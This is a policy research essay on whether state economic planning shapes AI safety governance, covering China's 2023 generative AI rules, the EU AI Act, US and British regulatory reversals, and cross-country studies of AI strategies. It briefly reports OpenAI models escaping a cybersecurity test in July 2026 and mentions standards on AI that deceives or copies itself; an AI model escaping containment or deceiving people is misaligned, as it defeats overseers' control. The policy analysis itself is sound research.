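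In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought merging Western efforts would reduce competition between companies but could intensify it with China. On balance they opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. Whoever controls nearly all the compute can refuse it to competitors, critics and independent researchers. That danger also exists when a few companies own the machines, though customers can change supplier and a government can regulate all the companies. Public machines on the scale of Jean Zay or Isambard-AI widen access by giving computing time to people who could not afford to buy it.

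### Has any government used planned compute as a safety control?

China is the best equipped to detect unusually large training runs, since a platform that monitors computing across the country could also flag them. Its plans do not include this use. The fifteenth plan puts its AI safety commitments and the computing network in separate chapters. An earlier national compute plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for officials to coordinate development and security, where security means protecting networks, applications and the supply of equipment.

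Britain has used public compute to support safety research. When the government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. This access helps public scientists study models but does not restrict companies that train them elsewhere. The French auditors also mention evaluating language models among the uses driving demand for Jean Zay. Researchers there can look for dangerous behaviour but have no power to make developers fix it.

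The United States has come closest to central oversight of computing power, through rules for companies' machines rather than state ownership. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, and required companies to report very large computing clusters. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. American export controls still limit other countries' access to chips, but they mainly aim to hold back China's military and technological progress and don't make American developers more careful.

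Biden signed another order a week before leaving office, offering federal land for large AI data centres. Companies that used the land would have had to meet security standards and allow assessment of the national security risks of models developed there. This would have made safety a condition of a planned computing programme. Trump revoked the order that July but continued to offer federal land for data centres.

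## When growth and AI safety conflict, which gives way?

All four governments have weakened, opposed, repealed or postponed AI rules partly because they feared holding back their own companies or losing foreign ones. China's planners took part in one of these decisions, but the American and British governments made similar choices without a planning body. The Chinese rules mainly covered chatbot output, while several of the Western ones dealt with catastrophic risk.

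### China's rules for generative AI

On 11 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI. The public had until 10 May to comment. The final version appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from legal experts, research institutes tied to the industry ministry, and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Baidu had opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft came out. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that Baidu quietly lobbied for looser rules, while Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments.

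| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Security assessment | Required before any service opens to the public | Required only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent the model from repeating it within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
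| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Users' real identity | Providers must check it | No such duty |
| Penalties for serious violations | Suspension or closure of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |
| Use inside a company or laboratory | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Political content | Output must reflect "core socialist values" | The same duty, which users now share |

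Most of these comparisons come from Sun and Zeng. The Library of Congress (2023) describes the change to security assessments, and Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) describes the end of identity checks.

Some of the changes made the rules workable. No developer could guarantee the accuracy of all the internet text used to train a language model, so under the draft the CAC could have found almost any Chinese chatbot in breach. Dropping the ban on profiling is harder to defend on these grounds, because a company can comply with it by not building profiles.

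The lighter penalties matter less than they seem to. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, a trivial sum for Baidu, and the final rules still refer offenders to older laws with their own penalties, such as the Cybersecurity Law. On Sun and Zeng's reading, the final text also made inspections stricter by requiring companies to hand over training data and algorithms, where the draft had asked only for descriptions.

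The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version. The NDRC, the planning ministry, signed second, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the order of signatures is one measure of a Chinese ministry's influence. The NDRC was also gaining a wider role at the time through reviews of new regulations' effects on the economy and business confidence. The final rules added three articles favourable to business, which promise equal emphasis on development and security, encourage new uses of AI, and support shared data and computing power.

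This is the best evidence that Chinese planners changed an AI rule to favour growth, but it is circumstantial, because the police ministry also signed the final version and the signatures do not show which ministry asked for which change. The weak economy gave every ministry a reason to relax the draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the month before the final rules came out. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) presented the looser text as an acknowledgement that China needed to compete for leadership in AI.

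Companies adapted quickly. By 4 September 2023, eleven had reportedly received approval to offer their services to the public. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024.

### What the security assessments test

Unlike Britain, China still requires many companies to have a chatbot assessed before the public can use it. Most of the assessment's content comes from TC260, the standards committee that also wrote the frameworks describing loss of control. In February 2024 it published basic security requirements that list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates socialist values, and the others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

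A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. When testers check the answers by hand, they draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

This method finds common faults but would probably miss a rare, very dangerous one. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in response to one question in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random questions would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no such answer. Even if one did turn up, the model could still pass, because the standard allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

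Such a pass mark makes more sense for political content than for dangerous instructions. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen threatens the Party less than a social media post that millions might see. But a working recipe for a pathogen could do enormous harm even if it reached only one person.

CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that China's standards reflect leaders' concern about content the Party finds objectionable, and that it is unclear how far companies will follow them. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts China's focus on information control and data protection with a California law that requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people.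 TC260's 2024 document does tell developers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but sets no test for either.

The exemption for internal use leaves another gap. The OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 were not yet meant for public use in that form. Under the 2023 rules, a Chinese developer could run a similar test without a security assessment.

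The assessments could still be useful for catastrophic risk. The CAC can already require tests before release, and its staff have examined hundreds of services. Adding tests for dangerous abilities would be easier than building a new testing system, though the CAC would need different experts from those who check political answers.

### The delayed AI law

According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft of a general AI law to the legislature in 2024. That April, a group of legal scholars published the second version of their own "model law", which would require developers to get a licence for activities on a "negative list" and only to register other activities. A licence for the most dangerous models would go further than anything in the 2023 rules, but the State Council did not publish its draft, so nobody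 outside the government knows whether it included one.

Progress on the official law then slowed. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not moved up the State Council's list of priorities for 2025. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes a shift from a standalone law towards promoting the "healthy development" of AI within existing law. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the same push for growth that softened the 2023 rules. AI Safety in China reports that lawmakers still added some AI safety provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

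The legislature's work plan for 2026 lists AI among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft and which the legislature will take up if circumstances allow. Fifteen other bills are due for further review, and 19 for a first reading.

Ministries have sounded more eager to legislate. In May 2026 the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Wu Zeng, a deputy justice minister, made a similar promise at a press conference. Wu listed the law under scientific innovation, next to legislation for the "low-altitude economy" (businesses such as drone delivery), according to the news site Huanqiu.

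At the end of July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi compared AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily, the technology site IT Home reported. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards covering a system's whole life. Caixin reported the promise but gave no date for a bill, and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

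In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defended the slow approach. They argued that AI carries very different risks in different industries, so rules for each sector can be more precise than a general law. They wanted lawmakers to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development, while filling gaps in areas such as liability. They thought the rules on registration and security assessments should eventually become higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce.

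Their argument is reasonable for medical software or self-driving cars, which already have specialist regulators. It works less well for a frontier model that a company uses internally, because the model belongs to no particular sector until someone applies it in one.

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The planners are asking for more rules too, and the ministry that co-signed the softer text of 2023 now promises a general law. It is still unclear what that law would require of developers, and a law for "healthy development" might do more to open up data than to restrain dangerous models.

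### Does "coordinating development and security" rank the two?

Chinese officials use the phrase "coordinating development and security" to justify both regulating and holding back from regulation. The verb, *tongchou*, means planning several things together as parts of a whole. In a May 2025 white paper, quoted by Lau (2025), the government claims to be "consolidating security in development while seeking development in security". Shangguan, in *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China*, presents balancing development and security as a basic task of Party rule since 1949.

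The formula literally puts neither first, but some Chinese scholars have read it as favouring growth. Zhang Linghan, a leading expert on AI law, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (Carnegie Endowment's translation). If that is true, any rule that slows AI development is a security risk, and growth will usually take priority. But Xi Jinping has also called security the precondition for development, which suggests the opposite order. Rebecca Arcesati, in Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes the two aims as both reinforcing each other and competing.

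Whether growth or safety gives way seems to depend on circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. From 2020 to 2022, when they thought China had largely caught up in AI, they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, blocked its affiliate Ant Group's stock listing, and wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms. After ChatGPT showed that China trailed the United States and the Chinese economy weakened, they relaxed the generative AI rules.

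Leaders used the language of development and security throughout, so their wording does not predict what they will do. The cycle theory predicts this better, but it is based on only a few turns of the cycle. Its next test is already difficult, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored leaders' confidence while the economy remained weak.

Carnegie Endowment notes that until about 2023, Chinese discussion of AI safety was largely about content. For most of this period, then, "security" in the formula did not mean keeping control of advanced AI. A government can strictly regulate what a chatbot may say with almost no scrutiny of its capabilities.

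### France and the EU AI Act

France's conflict between growth and safety became acute in Brussels. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed legal duties for the makers of foundation models. By October, negotiators were discussing heavier duties for the makers of the most powerful models.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and jointly proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring software, and leave the underlying models mostly alone.

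The French developer Mistral, then less than a year old, wanted much the same. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, written in mid-2024 by someone who had worked with the French government on AI governance, says that Mistral lobbied to remove the rules on general-purpose models from the EU AI Act. It adds that Cédric O, the former digital minister who had invested in Mistral, worked to loosen them. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that a general-purpose model is like a programming language, and that regulators should check the products people build with it.

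This argument has some merit, because a hospital's diagnostic tool needs different tests from a bank's chatbot. But some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, every product built on it may have the same ability, and a small firm selling one of those products may be unable to remove it.

The French push mostly failed. On 8 December, the EU institutions agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for models with systemic risk. Three days later, President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France still joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024. The same month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which drew criticism because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the big American tech companies.

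Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2025, Mensch and other European executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but the EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

*Introduction to French AI Policy* offers another explanation for the French position. It describes a French AI safety community of about 20 people and says hardly anybody had tried to make the case for safety to the government. On this account, ministers heard Mistral's arguments and few others. This explanation is incomplete, since French ministers also knew that Britain had just held a summit on the dangers of AI.

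### The American repeal and the fight over state laws

The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 was the federal government's main attempt to learn about dangerous models before their release. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers to report to the government. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation.

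President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that made America's "global AI dominance" the goal and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers in September 2024 but had not finished the rule. Developers continued to share models with the federal testing centre voluntarily. Participation is also voluntary under the order on early access that Trump signed in June 2026.

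States had begun to write their own rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required makers of the largest models to guard against mass deaths and to be able to shut their models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost even if their uses were harmless. A year later he signed a lighter law, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Singer contrasts this later law with China's rules.

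Trump's allies in Congress tried to stop such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters said companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules, and OpenAI had asked the government that March for relief from state laws. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Some worried about catastrophic risk, but many cared more about children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

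Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws officials considered onerous. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and California's took effect three weeks later.

### Britain's postponed bill

Rishi Sunak's government openly chose to delay legislation. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because the state could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet understand. His government relied on the new institute to build that understanding.

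Labour promised more in its 2024 manifesto, pledging binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative programme, the Labour government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year. The bill would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute more independent of ministers.

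The bill did not appear. In February 2025 Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the government delayed it by at least another year, saying it wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, over which it was fighting the House of Lords. Andy Burnham has since postponed domestic legislation again while he seeks an international agreement.

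Each delay had an explanation, but together the delays have left the institute without the legal powers ministers promised it. Of the four countries, Britain has the widest gap between what its government says about losing control of AI and what it requires of developers.

### Planning, ambition or lobbying?

| Government | Rule in dispute | Result | Did it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
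| China | Draft generative AI rules, 2023 | Softened within three months | No |
| China | General AI law | Delayed since 2024 | Unknown |
| France | EU duties on general-purpose models, 2023 | Adopted despite French opposition | Yes |
| United States | Reporting duties in the 2023 order | Repealed in January 2025 | Yes |
| United States | State AI laws | Congress refused to override them in 2025, and the president turned to the courts | Some of them |
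| Britain | Bill on the most powerful models | Postponed repeatedly since 2024 | Yes |

These cases give little support to the claim that planning states more often put development ahead of safety. The United States repealed a duty aimed at catastrophic risk, and Britain never enacted the one it promised. China did soften its rules, but mostly on accuracy, privacy and the breadth of its assessments, and it kept almost all of its political control of content. It had no legal duty on catastrophic risk to remove, so there is little evidence of how it chooses between growth and preventing catastrophe.

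Planning also explains the timing poorly. China had five-year plans both when it cracked down on technology companies and when it eased off. France had the same weak planning body before and after Mistral was founded, and Germany sided with France in Brussels without a comparable tradition of national plans. Planning may still have affected the form of China's decision, because it gave a ministry responsible for growth a formal say in an internet regulator's rules.

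Lobbying was visible in China, France and the United States, but its success varied. Baidu and its allies got much of what they wanted within three months, while the US Senate voted almost unanimously against American companies that wanted to override state laws. Mistral was too small to threaten the French government, but its arguments influenced ministers because they already wanted a French rival to OpenAI and because a former minister was making the case.

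Industrial ambition is the explanation that fits the most cases. Chinese officials wanted to catch up with the United States, Macron feared that Europe would stop inventing things, Trump wanted dominance, and British ministers wanted AI companies to invest. But politicians who have yielded to a company are also likely to talk about national competitiveness, so researchers cannot fully separate ambition from lobbying using public statements. Internal drafts would help them do so, particularly the versions of the Chinese rules that circulated among the seven agencies between May and July 2023.

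## Does planning predict safety policy across many countries?

Four countries differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of planning. Researchers have compared larger groups of countries and have not found that planning states treat AI alike. They have less evidence on safety because the main studies measured neither planning nor catastrophic risk.

### Counting the measures in 23 strategies

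*Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) examines the official AI strategies of 22 countries and the European Union. It identifies 1,829 measures that governments proposed and sorts them by type, such as laws, public investment, tax breaks, new institutions and voluntary labels. The study covers documents collected up to the end of 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. It leaves out Britain, which had not yet published its strategy.

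They then compared each government's mix of measures with four ideal types. An entrepreneurial state promotes the technology's development through public investment, further strategies, research networks and public education. A regulatory state passes laws, sets up oversight bodies and collects data. A market-oriented state prefers financial incentives and voluntary standards, while a "self-regulation-promoting" state helps companies regulate themselves. The entrepreneurial type is closest to Johnson's plan-rational state, though a government can invest heavily without a national plan.

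Djeffal and colleagues scored the matches using fuzzy sets, which let a country belong partly to a category. A score of 1 means full membership, 0 means none, and 0.5 is the midpoint. A country can score highly on several types.

| Country | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
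| South Korea | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| China | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| France | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Scores from 0.70 to 0.84 count as a strong match and those from 0.55 to 0.69 as a weak one. China, Japan and South Korea have planning traditions and look entrepreneurial, but Germany also looks entrepreneurial and has no such tradition. France and Russia, with long histories of indicative and directive planning, score lower than the United States.

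France's score of 0.04 probably reflects its strategy document more than the role of its state. The French strategy contained 21 policy instruments, against 219 in China's and an average of 84. Sweden also had 21 and Austria had 10, and they scored 0.10 and 0.03 as entrepreneurial states. The score depends on above-average numbers of investments, programmes and networks, so a government whose strategy lists few instruments can easily appear hands-off. Yet the French state spent €1.3 billion on the first phase of its strategy, according to its own auditors.

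The study's closest measure of safety is its coding of public responsibility. Djeffal and colleagues classed 400 measures, or 21.9 per cent, as concerned with the responsible development of AI. Entrepreneurial and regulatory states listed more of these measures, but they also listed more measures of every kind. The share of a strategy's measures concerned with responsibility barely varied with the type of state, although the researchers had expected market-oriented states to leave responsible development to others. The one significant link was between entrepreneurial states and measures that use AI to pursue social goals.

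That counts a little against the idea that interventionist governments neglect safety, but "responsibility" here has little to do with catastrophic risk. It covers protecting people's rights, consulting those affected and putting AI to good use. One example, a Chinese proposal for early warnings about energy consumption and pollution, would not help anyone stop a model that had escaped its operators' control.

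Djeffal and colleagues also found that ten strategies, including China's, matched both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory type. They concluded that the main divide is between active and passive states, and that most governments are willing to promote AI and regulate it at the same time. Governments can easily promise both growth and protection in a strategy, because they only have to choose between them later, when a specific rule would delay a product. Djeffal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how governments portray themselves, and that American practice in particular might look very different.

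### How China came out as the most decentralised

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing compared eight countries and rated China's AI governance the most decentralised, at 0.97 out of 1. The United States scored 0.88, Germany 0.69, France 0.52, Brazil 0.32, India and Singapore 0.18 each, and Russia 0.02.

They built the scores from several indicators:

- the number of national AI strategies and laws
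- the number of local AI policies and laws
- a rating of how active companies, universities and civil society are in responsible AI
- the number of open AI models and datasets
- the number of developer communities

Sun and Chen combined the indicators using a method that gives more weight to those on which the countries differ more. France's combined value was 0.154 and China's was 0.768. Sun and Chen then converted these values into fuzzy scores using three anchors. A value of 0.671 corresponds to a score of 0.95, a value of 0.137 to 0.5, and a value of 0.067 to 0.05.

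France's value is just above the middle anchor. The standard conversion divides its distance from the middle by the distance between the middle and upper anchors, and multiplies the result by three:

z = 3 × (0.154 − 0.137) ÷ (0.671 − 0.137) ≈ 0.096

The score is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which gives 0.52. For a country below the middle, the lower anchor replaces the upper one. The same steps reproduce all eight published scores.

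The result depends heavily on the choice of anchors. If Sun and Chen had set the middle anchor at 0.16 instead of 0.137, France would have scored 0.45 and counted as slightly centralised. Their three anchors also match the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of the eight countries' own values. The score therefore measures each country relative to the other seven, and four of the eight had to count as decentralised however tightly their governments controlled AI.

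The indicators are a bigger problem, because several of them measure size. China has more than 30 provincial-level governments and hundreds of cities that can issue AI policies, whereas Singapore is a city-state with hardly any local government. Many Chinese cities also name AI in their plans because the central government has made it a priority, but each of these plans still counts as evidence of decentralisation.

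The figures for open models and developer communities come from *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to judge how effective a country's governance is, not to measure central control. They are raw totals, not adjusted for population. The 2025 edition (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that China and the United States together had more than 70 per cent of the open models and datasets among 40 countries. Any index that relies on such totals will tend to put those two countries at the top.

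Sun and Chen describe China's "experimental localism", in which provinces and cities try out policies before the rest of the country, and note that Shanghai passed the first provincial AI regulation in 2022. Local officials do have real room for initiative, but the central government can take it away, as the NDRC did when it barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The index measures how many bodies take part in AI policy, and gives little information about which of them can overrule the others.

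Sun and Chen explain the scores by income, research capacity and ethical risk. High income combined with strong research capacity was associated with decentralisation, while ethical risk made little difference. This result is partly circular, because a large AI industry produces the papers, patents, AI systems and supercomputers used to measure research capacity, as well as open models and developer communities. Sun and Chen also found that the result did not hold under a stricter statistical threshold.

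Sun and Chen use planning only to explain an exception. Singapore's income and research capacity suggested that it would be decentralised, and when it was not, they pointed to its "tradition of centralized developmental planning". If planning generally had that effect, China should have scored low too. Russia, India, France and China all have planning traditions, but their scores range from 0.02 to 0.97.

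### Sorting 56 strategies by their wording

In a larger comparison, Antoine and Chalmers looked only at the wording of the strategies. Their 2026 article in LSE Business Review, *How countries write their AI futures*, uses x.Machina, a database of AI policy that they founded. They scored the text of each of 56 countries' latest main strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on particular keywords, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

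A statistical procedure then grouped countries with similar profiles into four clusters. Antoine and Chalmers tested the common idea that countries follow an American, European or Chinese model, and found no such blocs. China clustered with India, Japan and Singapore, and France with Germany, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

The table sorts the 36 countries named in the article by planning tradition. The sorting is a judgement about each country's history and not part of the x.Machina data. Estonia, Lithuania and Moldova count as having a planning tradition only because of Soviet rule.

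| Cluster | Planning tradition | Brief or disputed | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Estonia, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru | Argentina, Greece, Singapore | |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea | New Zealand | Canada, Germany |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Moldova | Belgium, Ireland, Italy | Australia, Austria, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, United States |
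| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi | United Arab Emirates | Finland |

Countries with planning traditions appear in all four clusters, so planning does not lead governments to write one kind of strategy. They are least common in the growth-oriented cluster, where they make up 5 of the 14 named members, compared with 14 of 22 in the other three. This seems to contradict the claim that planners put development first. But the article leaves out 20 of the 56 countries, and it often names a country because its grouping is surprising. Bangladesh and Ethiopia, for example, are included to show that America's cluster is not exclusively Anglo-American. The proportions might be quite different if all the countries were named.

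None of the eight themes is safety. Passages about biased hiring software and loss of control would probably both add to a country's score for ethics or regulation, so a government could be placed in an "ethics and regulation" cluster without having considered catastrophic risk.

A country's cluster can also depend on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of July 2025, but note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States in a different cluster. The choice of document matters for China too, because its safety frameworks describe loss of control and its five-year plan does not.

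### Different coding, different neighbours

If planning strongly shaped AI strategies, the same countries should group together whichever method a researcher used, but the groups change with the method. France most resembled Austria and Sweden in the count of measures, and Germany and South Korea in the x.Machina clusters. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), an earlier comparison of 34 strategies, gave France exactly the same profile as Serbia.

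Denford and colleagues rated each strategy high, medium or low on six subjects. They rated China high on AI governance, which included security, regulation and risks, but low on managing algorithms, because its strategy did not discuss ethics, bias, transparency or trust. India's strategy discussed all four. They still grouped China, India and Japan as countries that emphasize AI's promise more than its perils. This grouping fits the claim about planners and growth, since all three countries have planning traditions, but it fits their own ratings less well.

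Strategies have also become more alike, which leaves less for planning to explain. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) examines 74 national strategies available in English. Of these, 71 support research, 68 support ethical use of AI, and 59 aim to make the country an AI leader. Only 23 make human rights a goal, and only 15 include national security as one. Fewer than 30 concentrate on laws and regulation. Because nearly every government endorses ethical AI, that endorsement doesn't distinguish countries that plan from those that don't. The rarer commitments are more informative, especially those that cost money or restrict a company.

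### Datasets that look for catastrophic risk

*Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) scores 40 countries in six areas, one of which is whether governments and companies have strategies to prevent existential risks from AI. It comes from a Beijing team led by Zeng Yi, the scientist who had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction.

On that part, every government was rated as having no strategy, so there is no variation among governments for planning or any other factor to explain. Countries' scores on the part differ only because of company grades, which make up 40 per cent of it. The United States gained from Anthropic's D+ and Britain from Google DeepMind's D, while the Chinese developer Zhipu got an F.

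A uniform zero also hides differences between countries. Britain gets the same government score as Peru, although Britain's institute had included loss of control in its work since 2023 and Peru had no AI safety institute. The index appeared in February 2025, before China published its second safety framework and the EU's duties for frontier models took effect. Repeating the exercise now, with more than two possible grades, would probably show some variation.

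The index's overall scores do vary, from 76.0 for the United States to 15.8 for Peru. Britain scores 74.6, China 72.7, South Korea 70.3, France 54.5, Germany 49.4 and India 27.5. Countries with planning traditions are near both the top and the bottom. The scores include cybersecurity, research papers, patents and attendance at summits, so they reflect wealth and the size of the research community as well as safety policy.

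The index also lists national AI safety institutions, which show what a government does more directly than a strategy does. Nine of the 40 countries had one. Of these, China, France, Japan and South Korea have clear planning traditions, Britain, Canada and the United States have none, and Argentina and Singapore are disputed cases. Britain and the United States were first, but the dates of the others depend on what counts as an institution. For example, the index dates France's from May 2024, when two public bodies agreed on a joint programme to evaluate AI, eight months before the government announced INESIA.

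A much larger collection could eventually support a finer test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 official documents by the risks they cover, including weapons and mass harm, and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Most of the documents are American, however, so researchers can't yet use it to compare planning countries with others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the language model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance.

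Counting mentions would be a poor measure even if the model made no reading errors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined how much detail American federal documents give on 24 types of AI risk. Most documents that mention a risk spend no more than a few sentences on it. For nearly every type, fewer than half of the documents that mention it meet the study's standard for good coverage.

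### What a better test would look like

A study of this question would first have to measure planning, with separate measures for a country's past tradition and its working system. To measure the tradition, researchers could count the years since 1945 in which a standing public body had an official multi-year plan in force. To measure the current system, they could give one point for each of the five features that Agacinski and colleagues found in the old French plans. China would score 5, or 4 if its controlled consultation does not count, and France's HCSP would score 3.

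Safety policy needs a scale that rewards action more than words. One possibility is:

| Score | What the government has done about the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | No official mention |
| 1 | A mention in an official document |
| 2 | A specific measure, such as guidelines or a research programme |
| 3 | Staff and money assigned to the risk |
| 4 | Legal power to require tests or stop a model |

Researchers would score each country's policy separately on two risks, misuse that could cause mass deaths and loss of control, and record the date of every policy step. On loss of control, Britain would score 3 because of its institute, and China would score at least 2 because of its 2026 guidelines on AI agents. The EU would need its own entry, because otherwise 27 governments would get credit for one law.

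To test the claim about compute, the team could estimate the share of each country's AI chips whose use the state decides. To test the claim about growth, it could list every proposed rule on dangerous models that drew economic objections and record whether each rule survived. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) offers a partial model. It rates AI policies from thirteen African countries for their emphasis on development and their treatment of safety, and classes some governments as "Development Champions" that pay limited attention to risk. It also cautions that such documents often promise more than a government can soon deliver, which is a reason to also check budgets and staff lists.

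Two people should code each document independently, in its original language and with the country's name removed where possible. Otherwise, a coder who expects China to neglect safety may read *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", as "security". The analysis would also have to control for income, political system, alliances and the presence of leading AI companies.

Even then, the small number of countries is a serious limit. Suppose a study compares 20 planning countries with 20 others, and finds that 50 per cent of the planners have a staffed safety body, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 30 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 90 countries in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Faveri and Bhasin found only 95 countries with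 a national AI strategy of any kind.

Following the same countries over time would partly solve this problem. Governments set the start dates of many plans long before anyone could know what AI would be doing that year. China and Malaysia started new five-year plans in 2026, Turkey in 2024 and Thailand in 2023. Researchers could compare safety staff and budgets before and after each new plan, using countries without a new plan that year to account for world events. If planning makes governments act sooner, spending should rise when plans begin. If spending rises everywhere after an incident such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, the incident explains the rise better than the plans do.

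## Could something other than planning explain the differences?

Countries with planning traditions differ from Britain and the United States in many other ways. China is a one-party state, France belongs to the European Union, and neither had one of the world's leading AI developers in 2023. Any of these differences might explain what the two governments did about AI risk. South Korea, Japan, India and Singapore help test these explanations, because each shares some of these conditions with China or France but not others.

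### Six rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is regime type. Leaders of a one-party state can impose a rule without parliamentary opposition, but they can also silence people who report problems. If regime type mattered most, the democracies' strategies would resemble one another and China's would differ from them.

Geography may matter too, since a government close to the leading developers can more easily learn about new models. If so, countries with frontier developers would probably set up safety bodies first. They may also want to protect those companies, so even if they start testing models early, they will not necessarily pass strict laws.

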